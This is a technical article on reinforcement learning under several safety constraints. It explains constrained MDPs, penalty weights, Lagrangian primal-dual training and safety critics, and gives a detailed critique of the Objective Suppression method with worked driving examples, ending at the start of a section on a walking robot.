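# Reinforcement learning under several safety constraints at once: Objective Suppression and its alternatives

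## What it means to learn under several safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have applied the method to games, robot locomotion and driving. In physical settings, the controller must also act safely. A car that hits a cyclist has failed, even if it reaches its destination quickly and scores well. Safe reinforcement learning handles safety requirements, usually by stating them as limits separate from the reward.

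Most real controllers face several safety constraints at once. A car has to avoid collisions and stay in its lane, and a manoeuvre that helps with one can hurt the other. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) proposed Objective Suppression for this situation. The method modifies a standard training update by shrinking the influence of the reward wherever a learned estimate of danger is high.

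### States, actions and the policy gradient

For example, a car learning to drive across a town might make ten decisions a second. The state $s$ is the information available to the controller at one moment: the car's position and speed, and the objects around it. The action $a$ is a choice of steering and acceleration. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and in practice is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. After each action, the car receives a task reward $R$ for progress along its route.

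Training aims at the expected total reward over a trip, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten seconds (a hundred decisions) ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The action value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the same sum for a car that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows its policy.

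The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J_R$ fastest. Up to a constant factor,

$$\nabla_\theta J_R=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The second factor is the change of parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $Q_R$ sets the size of that change. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn at once, which has a value of 10, or wait, which has a value of 8. Most algorithms first subtract the average value for the state, which is 9 if the policy picks each action half the time. The update then makes turning more likely and waiting less likely. If turning at once also carries a 5% chance of a collision, the update stays the same unless the calculation accounts for collisions.

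### One cost and one limit per constraint

The standard way to account for them is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Beside the reward, a CMDP has a cost function $C_i$ for each constraint, often 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d_i$ on the expected total of that cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

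$J_{C_i}$ has the same form as $J_R$, with the cost in place of the reward. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and the best feasible policy has the highest expected reward among them. Zhou and colleagues use a single limit $\epsilon$ for all constraints but let each cost have its own discount factor.

For the car, let the collision cost be 1 at a collision, which ends the trip, and let the lane cost be 1 the first time the car leaves its lane on a trip. Without discounting, the two expected totals are the shares of trips with a collision and with a lane departure. The operator might allow 1% and 5%. (No real operator would accept a 1% collision rate, but these numbers keep the arithmetic short.) *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) recommends such 0-or-1 costs because the limit is then a rate, which a designer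 can set without first running an unconstrained policy to find the normal range of costs.

### Why fixed penalties are hard to set

It is tempting to skip the constraints and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\sum_i w_i\,C_i(s,a).$$

Any ordinary algorithm can then maximise $R'$, but the weights $w_i$ do not directly control how often each constraint is violated. A weight of 100 on collisions subtracts 100 units of reward for each collision, and the resulting collision rate depends on what the car can gain by taking risks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) points out that, with a penalty of 100, the controller may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more reward elsewhere.

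Sometimes no penalty weight singles out the best policy. Suppose the car can drive fast, earning 10 per trip and colliding on 3% of trips, or slowly, earning 7 and never colliding. Under a 1% collision limit, the best plan is to drive fast on a random third of trips, which earns 8 on average with a collision rate of exactly 1%. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary without constraints. With a penalty of $w$ per collision, fast driving scores $10-0.03w$ and slow driving scores 7. The car therefore always drives fast if $w$ is below 100 and always drives slowly if $w$ is above 100. At exactly 100, every mixture of the two scores the same.

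In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a similar result for a problem with one variable: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ under a limit. A weight below 1 on $\sin x$ always gives a solution that breaks the limit. A weight above 1 always gives one that stays further below the limit than necessary, which makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be. No weight gives the optimal solution, which lies between these two.

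The search for weights is much harder with several constraints, because the weights interact. Roy and colleagues measured this on a simulated navigation task with up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a policy for every combination. With only the marker requirement, every policy satisfied the constraint and many also navigated well. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of 49 policies satisfied both constraints and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 policies did. Good weights may exist between the points of this coarse grid, but an engineer who has to train a network for each guess is unlikely to find them.

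Ramirez and colleagues object to using penalties for requirements that nobody means to trade away. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes such a requirement, just as raising its limit would, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. They do not reject penalties altogether, since a penalty may describe a preference, such as a smoother ride, better than a sharp threshold would.

### Lagrange multipliers and primal-dual training

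The usual alternative keeps the weights but lets training adjust them. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, and the reward and constraints go into one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

Primal-dual training alternates between two steps. The primal step changes the policy so as to raise $\mathcal{L}$. The dual step changes the multipliers so as to lower it, which gives the rule

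$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while the policy breaches its limit and falls while the policy is within it. Bista describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta=0$, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

Here is one dual step for the car, with $\eta=100$ and invented measurements from a batch of trips:

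| Constraint | Limit | Measured rate | Multiplier before | Change | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 | 100 × 0.02 = +2 | 102 |
| Lane departure | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 100 × (−0.03) = −3 | 2 |

The next primal step uses the policy gradient from before, with $Q_R$ replaced by

$$Q_R(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,Q_{C_i}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{C_i}$ is the expected future cost of the action. Imagine a van parked half in the lane. Squeezing past inside the lane has a task value of 9 and a 3% chance of a collision. Swinging over the line also has a task value of 9, with a 0.5% chance of a collision and a certain lane departure. Under the old multipliers squeezing past scores $9-3=6$ and swinging out scores $9-0.5-5=3.5$. Under the new ones the scores are 5.94 and 6.49, so the preferred manoeuvre changes. The car had lane departures to spare and too many collisions,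 and one dual step was enough to shift the balance.

This construction requires the limit to apply to an expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the reason: when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their values. An algorithm built for ordinary rewards can therefore optimize the weighted sum with few changes. This helps explain why Lagrangian methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, as *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports.

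The step size $\eta$ still has to be chosen, but the choice matters less than the choice of a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two on a classification task with one constraint, a 70% target for an average predicted probability. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the target as a penalty weight, while 15 did as a dual step size. The task was supervised learning, where the data do not change with the model, so the result is only indirect evidence for driving.

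In reinforcement learning, the multiplier accumulates past violations, as the derivation in *CSPO* (2026) shows, so it is still high when the policy first gets back under its limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault of controllers that react only to accumulated error. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, and reported better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

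How much this helps is less clear. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the modified rule and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says both methods still suffer from oscillation and frequent violations, and reports up to 74% fewer violations with a newer multiplier controller.

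Oscillation also matters after training. Some guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to the average over all the policies that training passes through, but an operator deploys a single policy, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) observes. If training stops at a bad point in the cycle, the deployed car will break the limit even if the average stays within it.

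### The safety critic

In the van example, the chance of a collision was known. In practice, a second network, the safety critic, estimates it. For each constraint, the critic learns $Q_{C_i}(s,a)$, the expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$. When a collision ends the trip and there is no discounting, $Q_{C_i}$ is the probability of a collision. For a cost that can recur, such as each second spent outside the lane, it is an expected total and can exceed 1.

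The critic learns from recorded steps. Each record holds the state, the action, the cost that followed and the next state. Training compares the critic's estimate with a target:

$$\text{target}=C_i+\gamma_{C_i}\,Q_{C_i}(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\gamma_{C_i}$ is the discount factor for that cost. Suppose the critic gives a 10% collision risk for approaching a crossing at speed. A moment later a pedestrian steps out, and the estimate for the new situation is 30%. Without discounting the target is 0.30, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the earlier estimate from 0.10 to 0.12. If the step ends in a collision, the target is 1. Over many trips the high values spread backwards from collisions to the decisions that led to them, so the critic can flag a dangerous approach well before the impact.

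*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained a critic in this way to estimate the probability of future failure, then restricted later policies to actions with a low estimate. Other methods use the estimate in the policy gradient, as above, or switch to a second policy when the estimate is high. Bista warns that when a second policy can take over, the critic has to learn from the action the car actually took, or it will attribute the outcome to an action that never happened.

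The critic's errors affect all of these uses. A critic has little data on situations that were rare in training, and those may be the ones that matter most. *Learning to be Safe* left such unfamiliar situations to future work. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that it errs on the side of caution. As a result, the policy may also avoid actions that were safe.

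### How a limit on the average can mislead

Even with a perfect critic, a CMDP can accept a policy that few people would call safe. Suppose 1% of the car's trips pass through a narrow street, and half of those end in a collision. Everywhere else the car drives faultlessly. The overall collision rate is

$$0.01\times 0.5=0.005,$$

or 0.5%, and the policy comfortably meets its 1% limit. Yet anyone sitting in the car as it turns into that street faces even odds of a crash.

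Primal-dual training would not remove this behaviour. Suppose the street is a shortcut worth 2 extra units of reward on the trips that use it, after counting losses from crashes. At a collision multiplier of 100, the penalty for entering is $0.5\times100=50$ units, so the car stays out. But a car that never collides is under its limit, so the multiplier falls with every dual step. Once it drops below 4, the penalty is less than the 2 units gained, and the car starts to use the street. The collision rate rises to 0.5%, which is still under the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling.

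If the limit applies in every state, the policy is no longer feasible, however rarely the situation comes up, because the expected future collision cost of entering the street is 0.5, fifty times the limit. Zhou and colleagues build their method on a limit of this kind, which they call a uniformly constrained Markov decision process (UCMDP). On average, meeting the limit in this example loses only 0.02 units per trip (2 units on one trip in a hundred) and prevents one collision every 200 trips. The limit still applies to an expectation, but one taken over what follows a given action instead of over all trips. Wachi and colleagues set out seven forms of safety constraint, the strictest of which must hold with certainty at every step.

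Measurements also show that the average cost is a poor guide to the cost of a bad episode. *Saute RL* reports safety costs for several methods on Car Goal, a task in which a simulated car has to reach a target. One Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 16.65, but the worst tenth of its episodes had costs of 51 or more, and the worst hundredth had costs of about 64 or more. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method that limits the expected cost at each policy update, had a mean of 16.75, with thresholds of 53 for the worst tenth and 73 for the worst hundredth. These figures come from the training period, and neither method had reduced the mean far below the 19.88 averaged by a policy trained with no constraint.

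### Constraints that help, hinder or exclude one another

Adding a constraint does not always make the problem harder. Slowing down on a bend reduces both collisions and lane departures, so the two constraints reinforce each other. They conflict beside the parked van, where steering around it lowers the collision risk but takes the car over the line. Both situations can occur on a single trip, so whether two constraints are compatible depends on where the car is.

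In the worst case, no policy meets every limit. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, a car that must never leave its lane, hit anything or wait longer than a minute cannot obey all three limits. Primal-dual training has no step that detects this, so the multiplier on the unmet constraint keeps growing. Roy and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by requiring a simulated character never to touch the ground. The multiplier rose without end, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward always summed to 1 kept training stable, but the constraint still could not be met. Ramirez and colleagues suggest using a multiplier that keeps growing as a sign that the limits may need to be reconsidered.

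A policy can also satisfy every constraint and be useless, like a parked car that never collides or leaves its lane. Roy and colleagues ran into this problem when they imposed five constraints together, each of which their method had handled alone. The policy satisfied all five but failed the navigation task entirely, and it could not improve without first breaking a constraint. They fixed this by adding success as a constraint, defined as reaching the goal in 99% of episodes, and letting its multiplier strengthen the main reward while success was too rare. The policy then broke some limits during training but eventually met them all and reached the goal. Such violations are harmless in a video game, the setting they had in mind, but training a policy for real roads this way would require a simulator.

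## How Objective Suppression works, and where its derivation is weak

The training rule has the same basic form in all three published versions of Zhou and colleagues' paper. It multiplies the task-reward term of the policy gradient by a factor that falls towards zero as predicted danger grows, and it subtracts a second term to reduce that danger. The final version derives this rule from the UCMDP.

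### A limit in every reachable state

A UCMDP asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit everywhere they can go:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\pi}_{C_i}(s,a)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all reachable } (s,a).$$

A state and action are reachable if the policy has some chance of arriving in that state and choosing that action. The limit does not apply to states that the policy never enters, so a car can satisfy it by staying out of a dangerous street.

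*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) uses the abbreviation UCMDP differently, for "utility-constrained" processes, which put risk-sensitive limits on the total cost. It makes a similar criticism of the ordinary CMDP, that the best policy may mix rare catastrophes with behaviour that is too cautious most of the time.

Zhou and colleagues use a corridor example to distinguish their UCMDP from rules that forbid certain states outright. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one such rule, which requires the cost of every step to satisfy a hard limit. In a version of the corridor example with invented details, a robot must pass through the corridor to reach its goal, and on 2% of crossings it slips and hits the wall, which ends the run. A rule against ever touching the wall makes every policy that enters the corridor infeasible, so the robot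 stays where it is. A UCMDP with a limit of 5% permits the crossing because the predicted cost never exceeds 2%.

This gap between the two models is narrower than it looks, because it depends on danger arriving suddenly. If the robot begins to skid a moment before it hits the wall, and nothing can stop the skid, then the skid is a reachable state with an expected cost of 1. The crossing now breaks the 5% limit, although the robot hits the wall no more often than before. The corridor argument also works only if the cost belongs to the action that causes the breach. The first version of *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) instead attaches each cost to a state and starts the sum at the current state. Under that definition, any state in which a breach occurs has an expected cost of at least 1, so a limit below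 1 forbids reaching it.

Some states are also unsafe under every policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so an obstacle 30 metres ahead makes a collision certain. The paper exempts such starting states from its safety limit. A UCMDP has no such exemption, so if every useful policy has some chance of reaching such a state, only useless policies are feasible.

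### One multiplier for every state and action

A CMDP has one Lagrange multiplier per constraint. A UCMDP has a separate limit for each state and action, so its Lagrangian needs a separate multiplier for each of them:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\lambda_i(s,a)\big(Q_{C_i}(s,a)-\epsilon\big),\qquad \lambda_i(s,a)\ge 0.$$

This lets the training algorithm put a heavy penalty on speed beside a school and a light one on speed on an empty motorway, which a single multiplier cannot do. A uniform penalty tends to make the policy too cautious in safe places and leave it unsafe in hazardous ones, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*.

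But a car's speed and position vary continuously, so there are infinitely many multipliers and no table can hold them. Ma and colleagues instead train a neural network to output them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe two problems with this. Multipliers already lag behind changes in the policy, and a network spreads each overshoot to neighbouring states, so it may penalise safe states near a hazard. The network may also lose valid penalties for states that the policy has stopped visiting. These are good reasons to avoid a multiplier network, as Zhou and colleagues do, although the 2026 paper also offers a more stable way to train one, with a proof that it converges under standard assumptions.

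The sum over all states is a further obstacle, since training only has data on the states that the policy visits. Zhou and colleagues therefore relax the Lagrangian. They replace the sum with an average over visited states and actions:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\lambda_i(s_t,a_t)\big(Q_{C_i}(s_t,a_t)-\epsilon\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the multipliers are fixed, and each action answers only for the reward and cost that follow it. The corresponding update is

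$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(Q_R(s_t,a_t)-\sum_i\lambda_i(s_t,a_t)\,Q_{C_i}(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This simplifies the exact gradient, which would also involve the multipliers of earlier and later states because their penalties include some of the same future costs. The update doesn't specify $\lambda_i(s,a)$, so Objective Suppression computes it with a fixed formula.

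### Switching objectives in hindsight

The formula comes from the idea of judging each action after a trip has ended. If no breach followed the action, the training update reinforces it according to its task reward. If a breach did follow, the update leaves out the task reward and aims to reduce the cost.

Zihan Zhou, the lead author, had used a similar switch for a problem unrelated to safety. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding several different ways of solving the same task. It trains policies one after another and requires each to differ from the earlier ones. If an earlier policy would have been likely to produce a run, the algorithm ignores the task reward for that run and rewards novelty instead. Runs that are new enough earn the task reward.

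Both halves of the switch mattered in the experiments. In a navigation task with four targets, where the smallest target gave the largest reward, only the switching method learned to reach it. A variant that added a novelty bonus to the reward got no further than a larger target with a smaller reward. In the game Monster-Hunt, another test removed the novelty reward and trained only on runs that were new enough. Few runs qualified at any point in training, and the policy stayed in the region it was supposed to leave. A safety method that only discarded dangerous trips could get stuck in the same way, which is a reason to train the policy to reduce the cost on those trips instead.

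For safety, let $z_{t,i}$ be 1 if risk $i$ occurs after step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{t,-}$ be 1 only if no risk occurs. The switching update is

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(z_{t,-}\,Q_R(s_t,a_t)-\sum_i w_i\,z_{t,i}\,Q_{C_i}(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the weights $w_i$ set the relative importance of the risks.

Zhou and colleagues name two difficulties with this rule. The first is noise. If a car squeezes past a parked van ten times and scrapes it once, nine trips reinforce the manoeuvre at full strength and one opposes it, although the car did the same thing each time. The second is that badly chosen weights let one objective dominate the rest.

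Reward-switching policy optimisation also used an explicit threshold for how different a run must be. Zhou, Fu and colleagues prove that solving their switching problem amounts to solving the original constrained problem with a somewhat stronger constraint. That proof does not carry over to Objective Suppression, which has no such threshold.

### From a switch to a suppression factor

To reduce the noise, the derivation averages the switch over everything that could follow an action. The average of $z_{t,-}$ is the probability that no risk follows, and the average of $z_{t,i}$ is the probability of risk $i$. For the van, the reward term always counts at 90% strength, instead of counting fully on nine trips and not at all on the tenth. The averaging is exact because $Q_R$ and $Q_{C_i}$ depend only on the current state and action.

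The algorithm does not know these probabilities, so it estimates them from the safety critics. It uses $Q_{C_i}$ itself as the probability of risk $i$. For the probability of no risk it uses

$$\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_j Q_{C_j}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the suppression strength. The factor is 1 when the critics predict no cost. At a total predicted cost of 0.2, it is 0.82 with $\kappa=1$ and 0.55 with $\kappa=3$.

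Putting both estimates into the switching update gives the final rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{supp}}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(e^{-\kappa\sum_j Q_{C_j}}\,Q_R-\sum_i w_i\,Q_{C_i}^2\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

with every $Q$ evaluated at $(s_t,a_t)$.

The risk term contains the square of the predicted cost $Q_{C_i}$, because the predicted cost is used both as the estimated probability that the switch flips and as the quantity that the update pushes down. A predicted collision cost of 0.6 therefore contributes 0.36, while a cost of 0.01 contributes only 0.0001. When a collision is rare and ends the trip, this counts its rarity twice. If the switching rule had used the cost observed on each trip, the average would have been $Q_{C_i}$ instead of its square.

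The squared term responds weakly to small risks, but the rule's first term responds much more strongly. When predicted costs are small, the suppression factor is close to $1-\kappa\sum_j Q_{C_j}$, so with $\kappa=3$ an action with a reward value of 10 loses about 30 units per unit of predicted cost. This reduction provides most of the protection against small risks, and the squared term matters mainly when danger is high.

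The implied multipliers appear when the suppression factor is taken outside the bracket:

$$e^{-\kappa\sum_j Q_{C_j}}\Big(Q_R-\sum_i\lambda_i\,Q_{C_i}\Big),\qquad \lambda_i(s,a)=w_i\,Q_{C_i}(s,a)\,e^{\kappa\sum_j Q_{C_j}(s,a)}.$$

The multiplier on each risk is zero where the critic predicts no cost of that kind, and it grows steeply as the predicted costs rise. Because the exponent contains all the predicted costs, a high collision risk also raises the multiplier on lane departures. The resemblance to the Lagrangian is incomplete because the factor outside the bracket varies by action, which can change which action scores best.

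Other methods also scale the reward by a learned estimate of safety. *SCPO* (2023) multiplies it by an estimated probability of staying safe. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adjusts it with a cost critic and adds a regularisation term to keep that critic from overestimating future risk. Objective Suppression is sensitive to the same error. With $\kappa=3$, overestimating the total cost by 0.2 removes 45% of the remaining reward term. If the critic misses a danger altogether, the task reward is not reduced.

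### A worked example

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist shortly before a blind bend. It can overtake now or wait. The critics predict the costs in the table, all the weights are 1, and the suppression strength is 3.

| | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reward value | 10 | 8 |
| Predicted collision cost | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Predicted lane cost | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Score with fixed penalties** | **9.30** | **7.93** |
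| Suppression factor | 0.122 | 0.811 |
| Reward after suppression | 1.22 | 6.48 |
| Squared risk term | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| **Score with Objective Suppression** | **0.85** | **6.48** |

The fixed penalty subtracts the predicted costs from the reward, giving $10-0.7=9.30$ for overtaking and $8-0.07=7.93$ for waiting, so the car learns to overtake. With suppression, overtaking scores $10e^{-2.1}-0.6^2-0.1^2\approx0.85$ and waiting scores $8e^{-0.21}-0.05^2-0.02^2\approx6.48$, so the car learns to wait. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the reward, which lowers the overtaking score by 8.78, while the risk term lowers it by 0.37.

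The comparison favors Objective Suppression because a penalty weight of 1 is very low for these rewards. Any common weight above about 3.2 would also make the car wait. A more durable difference is how the two rules respond to the scale of the reward. With a penalty weight of 4, multiplying all rewards by ten would switch the car from waiting to overtaking. Under Objective Suppression, waiting would still score higher, by about 64.8 to 11.9, because suppression removes a proportion of the reward instead of a fixed amount.

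In this example, lowering the suppression strength weakens the car's preference for waiting, and the car overtakes when the strength is below about 0.28. By this formula, stronger suppression should be safer, but on a simulated walking robot the lower of two tested settings produced fewer collisions.

The derivation has several gaps. What follows is analysis of the published formulas, with invented numbers, and not a set of experimental findings.

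### Rare states still count for little

A UCMDP is meant to protect rare states as firmly as common ones. The relaxed Lagrangian weakens this protection because it averages over the states the policy visits, so a state that comes up on 1% of trips supplies about 1% of the training signal.

Ma and colleagues prove that weighting each starting state's constraint by its probability leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that each state's multiplier can adjust freely. For example, a state that is a hundred times rarer can have a multiplier a hundred times larger to compensate. Objective Suppression can't make this adjustment because its multiplier depends only on predicted costs, so two states with the same predicted costs get the same multiplier, however often the car visits them.

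How much this matters depends on whether the policy network can treat the rare state separately. In the earlier example, half of the trips that enter the narrow street end in a collision. If a trip is worth 10 with the shortcut and 8 without it, entering scores $10e^{-1.5}-0.5^2\approx1.98$ and staying out scores 8, so the update favours staying out. The car learns this more slowly because it rarely reaches the street, but the update still favours the same choice. Objective Suppression does better here than an ordinary Lagrangian method, which eventually lets the car use the street.

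Now suppose the network responds to this junction much as it does to 99 harmless ones, where turning is worth 2 units more than going straight on. The harmless junctions together push towards turning with a strength of $99\times2=198$, while the dangerous one pushes against it with a strength of about 6, so the car learns to turn everywhere. To outweigh the harmless junctions in the relaxed Lagrangian, the multiplier at the dangerous one would have to be about 400, but the formula gives 2.2.

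### The limit disappears

The final update does not contain the limit $\epsilon$, so tightening the limit from 10% to 1% does not change the rule, and no multiplier rises if the trained car still collides too often. Ma and colleagues show that, in an optimal solution to a problem with a limit in every state, a multiplier is zero wherever the policy is comfortably within the limit. However, the implied multiplier of Objective Suppression is positive wherever the critic predicts any cost of that kind.

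The limit also can't be dropped as a constant, because the implied multipliers depend on the action as well as the state. Keeping it would therefore affect the choice between actions. If the multipliers depended only on the state, the limit would add the same amount to every action's score and could be left out without changing that choice.

The suppression strength $\kappa$ determines how much extra reward offsets added danger, but it doesn't set a limit on danger. With $\kappa=3$, an action that adds 0.05 to the predicted cost needs about 16% more reward value to compete, because $e^{0.15}\approx1.16$. An action that adds 0.01 needs about 3% more. Whether the trained policy meets a 1% collision limit therefore depends on the rewards available in the task. An engineer has to train the policy, measure its collision rate, and adjust $\kappa$ or the weights if the rate is too high. Fixed penalties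 are awkward because they require the same kind of search.

Leaving out the multiplier update has two advantages. The multipliers cannot build up during a run of violations and overshoot afterwards, which removes one cause of the oscillation seen in primal-dual training. They also stay finite when no policy can meet the limit, whereas primal-dual training would let them grow without bound. For example, when a collision is certain to happen and there is no other risk, the rule uses a multiplier of about 20 times the collision weight.

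A limit can also be reintroduced outside the update. Zhou and colleagues do this by combining the rule with Recovery RL, a method in which a second policy takes over when the critic's predicted cost exceeds $\epsilon$. The threshold does not guarantee that the prediction is right or that the second policy will succeed.

### Predicted costs that are not probabilities

$Q_{C_i}$ can be used as a probability only if a breach cannot recur. If the lane cost is 1 at every step outside the lane, a car that spends five steps outside it has a predicted cost of about 5, which is too large to be a probability.

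As a result, the rule can rank a collision above crossing a lane line. Suppose the car can swing over the line for five steps, with no collision risk, or stay in its lane and certainly hit a parked van. Both choices have a reward value of 9, with $\kappa=3$ and weights of 1. Swinging out has a suppression factor of $e^{-15}$, which nearly eliminates the reward, and a risk term of 25, so it scores about −25. Hitting the van scores higher, at $9e^{-3}-1\approx-0.55$.

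A smaller weight on lane departures would reduce the 25, but the weights do not appear in the suppression factor. The factor is therefore the same for one second in the wrong lane as for one collision if their predicted costs are equal. To make one count more than the other, the designer has to rescale the costs themselves.

There is a straightforward repair in the original *Recovery RL* (2020), which trains its critic on

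$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state breaches the constraint and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1-c_t)$ removes all terms after a breach, so the critic estimates a discounted probability that never exceeds 1. The definitions in the first version of Objective Suppression lack this factor, even though the method builds on Recovery RL. Adding it would make the error in the example above less severe, but the critic would then treat brief and long lane departures alike.

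Even with the repair, discounting understates distant dangers. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a predicted cost of 0.12, so at $\kappa=3$ the reward keeps about 69% of its weight.

### Risks that exclude one another

Zhou and colleagues also state a lower bound on the probability that no risk follows an action. The bound fails for risks that cannot happen together. Suppose a car skidding on ice will either hit a barrier on one side or leave its lane on the other, never both, with a 50% chance of each. The probability of escaping both is zero. Multiplying the separate chances of escape gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the suppression factor with $\kappa=3$ is $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. Both exceed zero, so neither is a lower bound.

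The damage is small in most cases. However the risks are related, the chance of avoiding all of them is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities. With $\kappa=3$, the suppression factor stays below this bound until the sum reaches about 0.94, so if the critics supply true probabilities, the factor is a valid lower bound on that chance over most of its range. With $\kappa=1$, the factor overestimates the chance for any set of mutually exclusive risks and for independent ones, though only slightly when the risks are low.

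### Negative rewards and the change between versions

Suppression lowers an action's score only when its reward value is positive. Multiplying a negative value by 0.1 brings it closer to zero, which raises the score.

Subtracting 12 from both reward values in the cyclist example, as a designer might do by penalizing the car for a late arrival, makes overtaking worth −2 and waiting −4. The difference is the same as before, so an ordinary policy gradient would treat the new rewards like the old ones. Suppression, however, scores overtaking at $-2\times0.122-0.37\approx-0.61$ and waiting at $-4\times0.811-0.003\approx-3.25$, so the car learns to overtake despite a 60% predicted risk of collision.

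The problem is worse in the first version of the paper, where the update uses advantages instead of raw values. An advantage is the value of an action minus the average value for the state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a positive advantage marks an action to encourage if it is computed from rewards, but one to discourage if it is computed from costs. Advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so unless all the actions are equally good, some always have a negative reward advantage.

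If the policy in the original cyclist example chooses each action half the time, the reward advantages are +1 for overtaking and −1 for waiting. Suppression shrinks the advantage for overtaking from 1 to 0.12, but the one for waiting only from −1 to −0.81. With the risk terms included, overtaking scores about −0.05 and waiting about −0.80. The first version of the rule therefore makes overtaking more likely, while the final version makes waiting more likely. With risk weights above about 5, the first version would also make waiting more likely.

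The second version of the paper switched to raw values, which avoids the problem as long as they are positive. They plausibly are for a car that earns reward for progress along its route, and a designer can often make them positive by adding a constant to all the rewards. But adding a constant also changes how cautious the car becomes, because suppression removes more when the values are larger.

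The second version also introduced the UCMDP and the derivation from its Lagrangian, and added a citation of reward-switching policy optimisation. The final version added the corridor example and results from real vehicles. It also describes the task and recovery policies as options, a standard term for sub-policies with their own conditions for starting and stopping.

The formula changed between the first and final versions of the paper, but the reported rewards and violation counts are identical for both the walking robot and the driving simulator. The two formulas can favour opposite actions, so the published figures cannot describe both, and it is unclear from either version which formula the experiments used.

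## A walking robot that must avoid obstacles and stay upright

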